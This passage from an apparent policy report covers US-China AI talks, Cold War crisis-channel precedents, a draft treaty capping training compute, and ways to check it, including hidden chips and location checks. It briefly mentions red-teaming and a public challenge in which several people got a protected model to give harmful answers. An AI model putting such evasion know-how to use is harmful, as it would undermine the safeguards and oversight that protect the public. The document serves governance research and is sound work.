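Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails but did not identify any of them. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange both governments had planned for November.

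Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These rules differ, because a drone that chose its own target in a minor clash would break the first but might comply with the second.

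More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Other governments cannot hold China to Bessent's account of the conversation, even if it is accurate, because he is an American official.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The original hotline was a teleprinter link that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. Each government had to keep its end of the link working continuously and deliver messages promptly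 to its head of government, but neither had to send any.

During the Six-Day War in 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow why US aircraft were flying towards the area. Without an explanation, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

The hotline needed no definition of an emergency because it left leaders free to decide when to use it. A separate 1971 agreement required each side to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The AI channel could follow either model. Officials can start using it before they settle what counts as an incident, unless it obliges them to report incidents, in which case they need a definition first.

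The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 regulated behaviour more directly. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, sometimes colliding, and their aircraft had been flying low over each other's ships. The agreement required ships to stay well clear and use recognised signals. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each navy also had to announce dangerous exercises, usually three to five days ahead, and exchange information about collisions and other incidents. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

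The American and Soviet governments kept both arrangements even when relations were very bad, including in the years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Neither limited the size of their forces, so complying did little to weaken them militarily. Both sides also stood to lose from an accidental war or a collision. At sea, a captain could see whether the other ship was keeping its distance, and the annual meetings let naval officers deal with most complaints without involving politicians.

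An AI channel would be similarly cheap, and both countries would benefit from avoiding mistaken retaliation. But a government cannot easily tell whether the other has withheld a warning, whereas a captain can see when another ship has come too close. AI companies would also usually learn of an incident before the armed forces did. Regular meetings might help, because the officials who run the channel could at least compare their accounts of incidents that had become public.

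A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. The September 2026 summit addressed military contacts. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

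### AI, tariffs and chips

The officials negotiating about AI were also negotiating about trade. Bessent and He discussed tariffs at the same New York meeting, and the September summit extended a trade truce by two months. Negotiators call it issue linkage when they make progress on one subject depend on progress on another. Discussing two subjects at the same meeting makes linkage easier but is not itself linkage.

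Linking two issues in one negotiation can make a bargain possible when each side cares more about a different issue. Suppose a Chinese promise to report AI incidents benefits the United States by 3 units and leaves China worse off by 1, while an American tariff cut benefits China by 3 units and leaves the United States worse off by 1. Neither government would make its concession without getting something in return. If they exchange concessions, each gains 2 units overall.

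In the same example, if Washington later restores the tariff, China is left with a loss of 1 and has a reason to stop reporting incidents, even though nothing about AI has changed. A dispute over soybeans or steel could then shut down a system meant to prevent a crisis.

China has suspended talks over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022, China cancelled military meetings and suspended climate talks after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In July 2024, it suspended arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Keeping AI formally separate from trade would avoid giving either side an agreed reason to close the incident channel, though it would not fully protect the channel.

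China has mainly wanted to bargain for access to chips. Loosening US export controls was one of Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. Greer had already said that the New York talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

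Singer thinks the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would ease export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. One difficulty is that China could abandon a safety measure overnight, but the United States could not easily recover chips it had already sold. Selling the chips in stages, as China met its commitments, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

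Leaving chips out also removes the benefit China wants most, so the United States has less to offer for any commitment that China would find burdensome. The tariff cuts under discussion are a weaker incentive. They cover about $30 billion of each country's imports, mostly consumer goods on the American side, and Bessent did not announce a final deal on them after Shenzhen. The leaders could return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

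### Technical exchange or negotiated commitments

MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks to be a technical exchange rather than a negotiation. Experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models for a few dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would also discuss how to reduce those dangers. The two governments would not trade concessions, and export controls, open-source models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

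This approach requires relatively little trust. A Chinese laboratory that learns a better way to stop its model from helping a terrorist has good reason to use it, whatever American companies do. Singer proposes something similar, with limits on what each side shares. For example, experts could discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts they use to extract sensitive information. Some in Washington still worry about sharing. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

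Others want the talks to produce commitments. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has argued for agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the two governments could define red lines on subjects such as cyber operations, biosecurity and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both goals too ambitious for now, and would wait to define red lines until the two sides have built some trust.

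The disagreement depends partly on which risks matter most. Exchanging information is enough for risks that each country would gain from reducing on its own, where what it mainly lacks is the knowledge to do so. It does much less about the race between the two countries, because slowing that race would take commitments from both sides and some way to check them.

The incident channel would not limit either country's AI development, but it would require more trust than comparing test methods, because each government would rely on the other to report embarrassing incidents. If both use it honestly a few times, they will have better evidence for attempting a harder agreement than comparing test methods could give them.

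The administration has so far leaned towards the modest version. Bessent presented the channel as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An exchange would avoid that objection, but MacCarthy and Schonander warn that the mismatch in Geneva could recur if China sends a senior politician. They want the United States to send officials of matching rank along with its technical experts.

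### The countries outside the room

Talks between the two countries leave out almost everyone who could be harmed by an AI accident. Neither government has promised to pass its warnings on to other countries, so Australia would not necessarily have heard about an incident like the one on its own portal. The two powers could agree on safety rules that also protect their lead. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, told the UN Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

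Singer accepts that the United States and China cannot make AI safe on their own, since measures such as better security at biological laboratories have to be global. But he argues that the wider effort still needs them to lay its foundation. Their large share of the world's computing power supports this, and two governments can agree on a definition of an incident much more easily than 193 can.

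The naval precedent also supports the reply. The Soviet Union signed similar agreements with Britain in 1986 and with several other Western countries over the next few years. In 2014 more than 20 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. But Britain waited 14 years for its agreement, and the later signatories largely had to work from a model that two other navies wrote.

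Other governments could reasonably ask for something sooner, such as a promise from both powers to warn a third country when one of their models threatens systems there. They may also want a place in the technical exchange, which MacCarthy and Schonander suggest could eventually grow into a wider network of government experts. The existing network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began in November 2024 without China.

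## Checking compliance, changing terms and leaving

Under a treaty that limited AI development, neither side could easily tell whether the other was complying, which is also the main weakness of the planned US-China incident channel. Arms control treaties have dealt with this problem for decades, with very uneven results.

Checking usually begins with declarations, in which each party lists what it has and where. Inspectors can then compare the list with what they find. Because parties must declare their sites, hiding one is a violation whatever goes on inside it. Some treaties provide for routine inspections of declared sites, and a few also let inspectors into undeclared ones.

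The parties to a treaty typically meet every few years to review how it is working. They seldom rewrite it, because amendments tend to need wide agreement and new ratifications. Some treaties have an easier procedure for changing technical details. If a party cheats, the others can suspend its rights, impose sanctions or go to the UN Security Council. Most arms treaties let a party leave after giving notice.

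### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each state reports how much material it holds, and inspectors check the reports using measurements, cameras and seals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the totals at over 700 facilities, 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Since 1997 states have also been able to accept an additional protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material.

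The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate and applies the same rules to every party. Its members have declared 97 production facilities and destroyed most of them under inspection. A party can also demand a challenge inspection of any place on another party's territory. The 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote, so the accused state cannot block it alone. But no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because finding nothing would embarrass the accuser.

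The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no inspectorate, and negotiations to add inspections failed in 2001. Its parties exchange information voluntarily and meet every five years. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

The IAEA's best-known success in detecting cheating came in North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors took samples at its nuclear complex, and chemical analysis showed that the government had done this several times. American satellite photographs then pointed to two undeclared sites that probably held the waste. The inspectors succeeded because they had a specific declaration to test and could take their own samples, and because a member state shared its intelligence.

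But detection did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and gave notice that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. When it left in 2003, it argued that only one day of notice remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and UN sanctions have not made it disarm.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for much longer without anyone proving it. Its secret programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The US government suspected a violation, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. The Soviet Union could also have vetoed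 any Security Council investigation. Even with a right to inspect, inspectors might have missed some of the work, since the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

The NPT is only a partial guide for AI, because the five recognised nuclear powers don't have to accept safeguards. An AI treaty would have to check the United States and China themselves. The American treaties with Moscow on missiles and warheads are closer precedents. One of them, START, led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The last, New START, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

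### A draft treaty for AI

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. They accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign it, and that signing would mean losing some benefits of AI and the American lead in the field. The draft is useful even to readers who reject its premise, because it contains specific numbers they can debate.

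It limits the computation that developers use to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report and approval by inspectors |
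| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper limit by mid-2025, so the draft would have held developers below a level they had already reached. For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

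To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip that was standard in AI data centres when the draft appeared. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Parties have 120 days to find and register these clusters and must update the register every 90 days. Monitors would also track each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and parties would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members. If inspectors can't establish what a facility's chips are doing, its operator must switch them off.

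The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed, take about a week to reach the lower training limit, 10²² operations, and two years to reach the upper one, 10²⁴. An owner with so few chips could therefore reach the lower limit but would find the upper one impractical. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass the upper limit in little more than a day.

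The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, make it cheaper to train, or produce more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Each government would need an agency to enforce the rules, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some relevant training.

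A new Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately, but only for 30 days. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee the body, and either country could veto the Council's decisions. The Council could amend the treaty without a vote of the other members, which would keep the treaty flexible but give those members little reason to feel that it was theirs.

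The same veto weakens the inspections. A challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. No single state can do this under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft partly makes up for this by permanently monitoring declared sites, forbidding parties to obstruct each other's satellites, and offering whistleblowers protection and asylum. But challenge inspections are meant for undeclared sites, and the two most important countries could still block inspections of theirs.

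A party accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council can then require more monitoring, make the party give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions" against it, whether or not it belongs to the treaty. These include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The party taking action must publish its reasons and stop once the threat ends, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

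### Which parts have precedents

Scher and colleagues discuss a precedent for almost every article. How close these come varies a good deal.

| Part of the draft | Nearest precedent | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits | A 1974 US-Soviet cap of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests | The limits cover private companies' ordinary business |
| Monitoring of declared sites | IAEA cameras, seals and inspections | Inspectors must work out what a chip is computing |
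| Tracking of new chips | Inspectors at former missile plants, who weighed and sometimes x-rayed vehicles | Monitoring covers a whole commercial supply chain |
| Research restrictions | The US law of 1946 that made nuclear weapons information secret by default | Many states restrict a large, mostly open field |
| Protective Actions | The bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 | Parties agree in advance not to retaliate |
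| Surrender of chips on leaving | None close | States usually leave with whatever they own |

The monitoring provisions have the strongest precedents. Nuclear inspectors already work in commercial plants, and the United States keeps two resident inspectors at each of its nuclear power stations. The precedents for the research restrictions are mainly national laws and voluntary restraint, such as the limits biologists set on some genetic experiments in 1975.

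The precedents for Protective Actions are the least convincing. Iraq and Iran had not agreed to be attacked, and both were much weaker than the states that bombed them. It is hard to believe that the United States would bomb a Chinese data centre, or that China would accept the attack peacefully because a treaty allowed it. A more believable penalty between two nuclear powers is that if one breaks the agreement, the other resumes its own AI development.

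Scher and colleagues say that a precedent shows a measure is possible, but not that it will work. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which they cite for its limits on warships, made governments scrap dozens of ships, but it ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice to terminate it.

### Ending or relaxing the limits

Most arms treaties ban things their members never expect to want back. But better safety methods could make limits on AI unnecessary, and governments will want to know in advance how good those methods must be for the limits to be lifted. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in eight treaties or treaty systems.

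| Treaty | Notice to leave | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| START and New START | 6 months, then 3 | New START expired in 2026 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan gave notice, which ended the treaty |
| NPT | 3 months | North Korea left; many states reject its withdrawal |
| Nuclear ban treaty | 12 months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
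| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after the first 3 | The United States left twice |
| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after the first 4 | None |

Finke gives the NPT's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but the treaty requires three. None of the eight sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

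Finke therefore proposes four criteria for judging any condition that would relax limits on AI. In order of importance, the condition should track the danger even when companies try to game it, leave governments enough freedom, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. No candidate does well on all four. A fixed expiry date, for instance, is easy to verify, but it doesn't track the danger, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence, since the limits themselves would have kept out the more dangerous models.

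Of the conditions Finke rates, only progress in safety research and in society's defences scores highly for tracking the danger, but experts don't agree on how much progress is enough. Finke describes *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. After the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first result would have relaxed them too early.

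Finke proposes imposing the limits first and settling the conditions later. The limits would last five years, while a new organisation worked out when to relax them. If the parties could not agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. The plan borrows from the ozone convention, under which governments agreed to do research before they accepted specific cuts. But it favours any government that wants the limits to end, because that government could reject every proposal and wait, much as opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons can.

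Finke would also let a party leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke considers a state outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to match the leaders and begins to build a data centre. Members would need to be free of the limits before it finishes. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken so far. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010. If no outsider could develop advanced AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

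Scher and colleagues have the opposite worry, that a member will leave in order to race. They require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must remove its large chip clusters from its territory or destroy them. A state that can build a data centre in four months could exploit Finke's shorter notice period. But the United States and China seem very unlikely to sign a treaty that they could leave only by giving up their AI industries. Finke's terms are less secure, but states are much more likely to sign them.

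### Better algorithms and hidden chips

A limit on computation weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²² in four years. Someone could then train it in little more than a week on 16 H100s, which they would need no permission to own.

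One response is to lower the limits. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that an expert panel revise them regularly, using broad tests of ability to see when a model matches an older one with less computation. This works only until the limits reach machines that ordinary people own. Scher and colleagues therefore restrict research in their draft to slow the progress itself. They admit that a few researchers with common hardware might go unnoticed, so the research restrictions, which keep the draft's other rules effective, are also the hardest to check.

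The August 2025 draft also concentrates on training, on the view that existing models could not do much to advance AI research themselves. Models have become much more capable since then. The draft acknowledges that more capable models would make it necessary to monitor how people use them as well, and that it is unclear how difficult this would be.

Another objection is that chips are easier to hide than uranium enrichment plants. They give off no radiation and can run in an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a site would have to be for inspectors to miss it. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, mainly because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Inspectors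 can't fully rule out even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is trying to hide it.

The draft's limit of 16 chips is about 600 times smaller than what satellites can reliably find, so inspectors would need other evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

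Their main reply is that monitors should need to search for hidden chips only once, when a treaty begins. Few companies make advanced chips, so monitors could track every new chip from the factory while the hidden ones aged. Scher and colleagues add that governments can search sales records and question technicians. These methods should work well against companies and smugglers, but a government hiding its own chips will not help to find them. China is also developing its own chip supply chain, so monitors may eventually have more factories to watch.

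Koopmanschap and Barten note that their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Missing one site would not necessarily be a disaster. The draft's limits are low partly to leave a margin, and a cheat trying to overtake everyone else would need far more than one day of computing.

### Secrets and the nuclear comparison

An inspector who can tell what a chip is doing might also learn how a company trains its models or what an army uses them for. The draft tries to limit this by barring inspectors from taking data or storage devices away, requiring the technical body to log its staff's access to training data, and letting sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and less on foreign visitors. IAEA inspectors already work under similar rules and face criminal penalties for leaks.

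These precautions are probably enough for counting chips or measuring electricity. They are less reassuring when a Chinese inspector has to read an American company's training code. The approved list of methods helps because runs that use only known techniques contain fewer secrets, but the data could still be valuable. A long-term solution may be hardware that can prove what a chip has computed without revealing the details.

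Critics also say that comparisons with nuclear weapons mislead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and lists the main objections to doing so. Critics point out that AI is software with many civilian uses, that it changes quickly, and that private companies lead its development. They add that governments don't agree about its dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

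Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the cases aren't closely alike, because failures are informative too. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as a way to preserve the American lead. China could see an AI treaty in much the same way if it left the United States with most of the world's computing power.

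This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to copy the IAEA. Hatz reports a better argument for copying it, from a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker. Baker thinks that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early, so the state of the technology matters.

### What is ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. Governments could use only a few of them now, including physical inspection, cloud companies' billing records and electricity data. Electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Software that classifies what a data centre is doing has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to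 fool it.

Remote checks of a chip's location should be possible soon. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds a simpler method, in which the seller asks a customer at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. A customer who has passed those chips on to a smuggler can't return them. The paper suggests that the United States use such checks to enforce its export controls, which would also test the checks for use in a future treaty. The checks only detect violations, so a government would still have to act on the results.

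The tools that would make inspection less intrusive are further from being ready. Ansari puts three at the research stage: tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, and switches that disable a chip when its licence expires. The meters could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Nvidia's H100 can already prove some facts about what it has run, but the feature does not yet work across the hundreds or thousands of chips in a large training run. Nobody has prototyped a system that would require several governments to approve a training run cryptographically.

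A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore depend mostly on inspectors inside data centres and on switching off any chips they could not check. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient for sites that inspectors know about. They did not study how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what either would do after catching the other breaking the treaty.

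## Research and unofficial talks that prepare negotiations

An AI treaty would need inspection methods that don't exist yet, and a government that doesn't want the treaty has little reason to pay for developing them. In nuclear arms control, private donors sometimes funded this kind of work instead. They also funded meetings where scientists from rival countries discussed what a treaty could contain.

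### What researchers contribute

Researchers can persuade governments that there is a problem to negotiate about, as atmospheric chemists did with the ozone layer. They can also supply definitions. The Council of Europe took its definition of AI from the OECD's work.

Scientists have limited control over the numbers in a treaty. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union arrived at their 1974 cap on underground nuclear tests. The director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could reply, Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150, because the US defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits, so the American weapons programme decided the number.

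Researchers can also show that checking compliance is feasible, and their meetings introduce people who later hold office. The American physicist Thomas Cochran recalls in *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026) that Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet weapons physicist, said nothing at a 1986 workshop in Moscow on monitoring nuclear tests. By October 1991, Mikhailov was deputy minister of atomic energy. At another workshop that month, Thomas Neff of MIT suggested to him that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel.

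The resulting deal used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads. It supplied around half the fuel for American nuclear power stations between 1993 and 2013, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). The influence is unusually clear in this case because the idea, the meeting and the official are all known. But Neff was also offering a nearly bankrupt government a source of income, which came to about $17 billion.

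### When governments listen to experts

Political scientists often discuss this kind of influence in terms of epistemic communities. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. The causal beliefs are especially important because they link a possible policy to its likely result.

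Haas expects governments to consult such a network when they are uncertain about how a problem works, because they may not know what is in their own interest. But it often takes a crisis to make them break from habit. If the experts disagree among themselves, politicians tend to settle the matter on political grounds. Leaders may also ask for advice to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. The distribution of power between states also limits how far expert advice can change what states do.

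AI meets some of these conditions. Governments are uncertain about it, and there has been at least one shock, Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos in April 2026. Washington and Beijing revived their talks shortly afterwards. The early nuclear age offers a parallel. A study by Zaidi and Dafoe, reported by Hatz, found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals for international control of nuclear technology that would normally have seemed naive. The opportunity passed without an agreement.

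AI experts differ widely on how likely a catastrophe is, but this may be less of an obstacle than it looks. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) found that the American experts who developed nuclear arms control were several factions with some common ground against their rivals. AI researchers who disagree about extinction could still agree on how to test a model for help with biological weapons.

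### Pugwash and the test ban

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists called for a conference on the danger of nuclear war. Within days Cyrus Eaton, an Ohio industrialist, offered to pay for it if the scientists met at his lodge in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Aristotle Onassis, the Greek shipping magnate, made a similar offer for Monte Carlo. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) describes how the organisers held out for money without conditions and planned to meet in New Delhi, until the Suez crisis made travel too difficult. They then accepted Eaton's offer, and the first Pugwash conference met in July 1957.

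Eaton alone paid for the first two Pugwash conferences, and his staff typed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and minutes at the second. Austria provided public money for the third in 1958, but the Americans still had to raise money for their travel. About a dozen donors gave $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton. In 1959 the organisers held a meeting without his money or staff. It went badly, and they returned to Pugwash a month later.

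Three leading American members wrote in 1960 that Eaton had never had any say in what the conferences discussed. But he embarrassed them by publicising his friendship with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and insisting on giving a speech in Vienna. The Americans worried that they looked like "Eaton's puppets" and announced that he could no longer fund the conferences.

This made them more independent and much poorer. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that the American Pugwash group estimated its needs at $50,000 in 1963, or roughly $410,000 in 2019 money, and usually operated on about half that. In 1964 it took in $21,000 and spent all but $500. The Ford Foundation then began to contribute, at one point giving about $20,000 a year.

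The best-known Pugwash proposal, from 1962, was a "black box", a sealed set of instruments that would record tremors without an inspector present. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government suspected a cover for spying. Pugwash held two conferences in England that year, a small one in Cambridge in August and another in London in September, according to *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962). American and Soviet scientists developed the black box idea at one of that year's meetings, according to British Pugwash (2025).

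British Pugwash credits this meeting, and the discussions that followed, with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963. Some evidence supports this claim. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered to accept a few automatic stations, or black boxes, on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. But the United States wanted more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. Instead, they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests legal. The black boxes were meant to detect underground tests, so the treaty avoided the problem the scientists had tried to solve. The Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about radioactive fallout also gave both leaders reasons to sign a treaty.

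Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) describes how Soviet participants did not at first accept the American argument that defences could undermine deterrence, and how their American colleagues worked hard to persuade them. The Soviet government later acted as if it accepted the argument, but it also had ordinary reasons to agree to the treaty, such as the cost of building defences and the risk of falling behind an American system.

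Participants were supposed to speak only for themselves, but some were not fully independent of their governments. China controlled its delegation, and the Communist Party in Czechoslovakia ruled out independent participation. Some American delegates kept in close touch with the White House, which improved their standing with foreign colleagues. Such contacts made the scientists less independent, but a channel between governments works only if the governments listen to the people in it.

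The evidence on Pugwash comes largely from people with a stake in it. Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders, wrote much of the early history. Karnofsky thinks the conferences have a strong claim to have influenced policy, but he relies on a literature review and says he has not examined a detailed case. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a funder that also works on risks from AI and would welcome evidence that an inexpensive project had succeeded. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that the scientists' efforts were important on the Soviet side, but notes that many observers consider their influence negligible.

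### The seismic stations of 1986

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a halt. Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. At the Moscow workshop in May 1986, he proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy and an adviser to Gorbachev, signed an agreement within days.

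The NRDC had about a month to start the project. Cochran (1987) wrote in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that it raised about $1 million in three weeks. In his 2026 interview, he recalled that three foundations gave half a million dollars each. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the first year's cost at $2.4 million. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* lists the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, the Ploughshares Fund and the W. Alton Jones Foundation among the donors.

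The first station opened in Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986, and two more followed by the end of August, all within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet test site. They helped with two technical disputes.

One concerned the size of Soviet tests. Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion, q, from the magnitude of the waves it produces:

magnitude = A + B log q + bias correction

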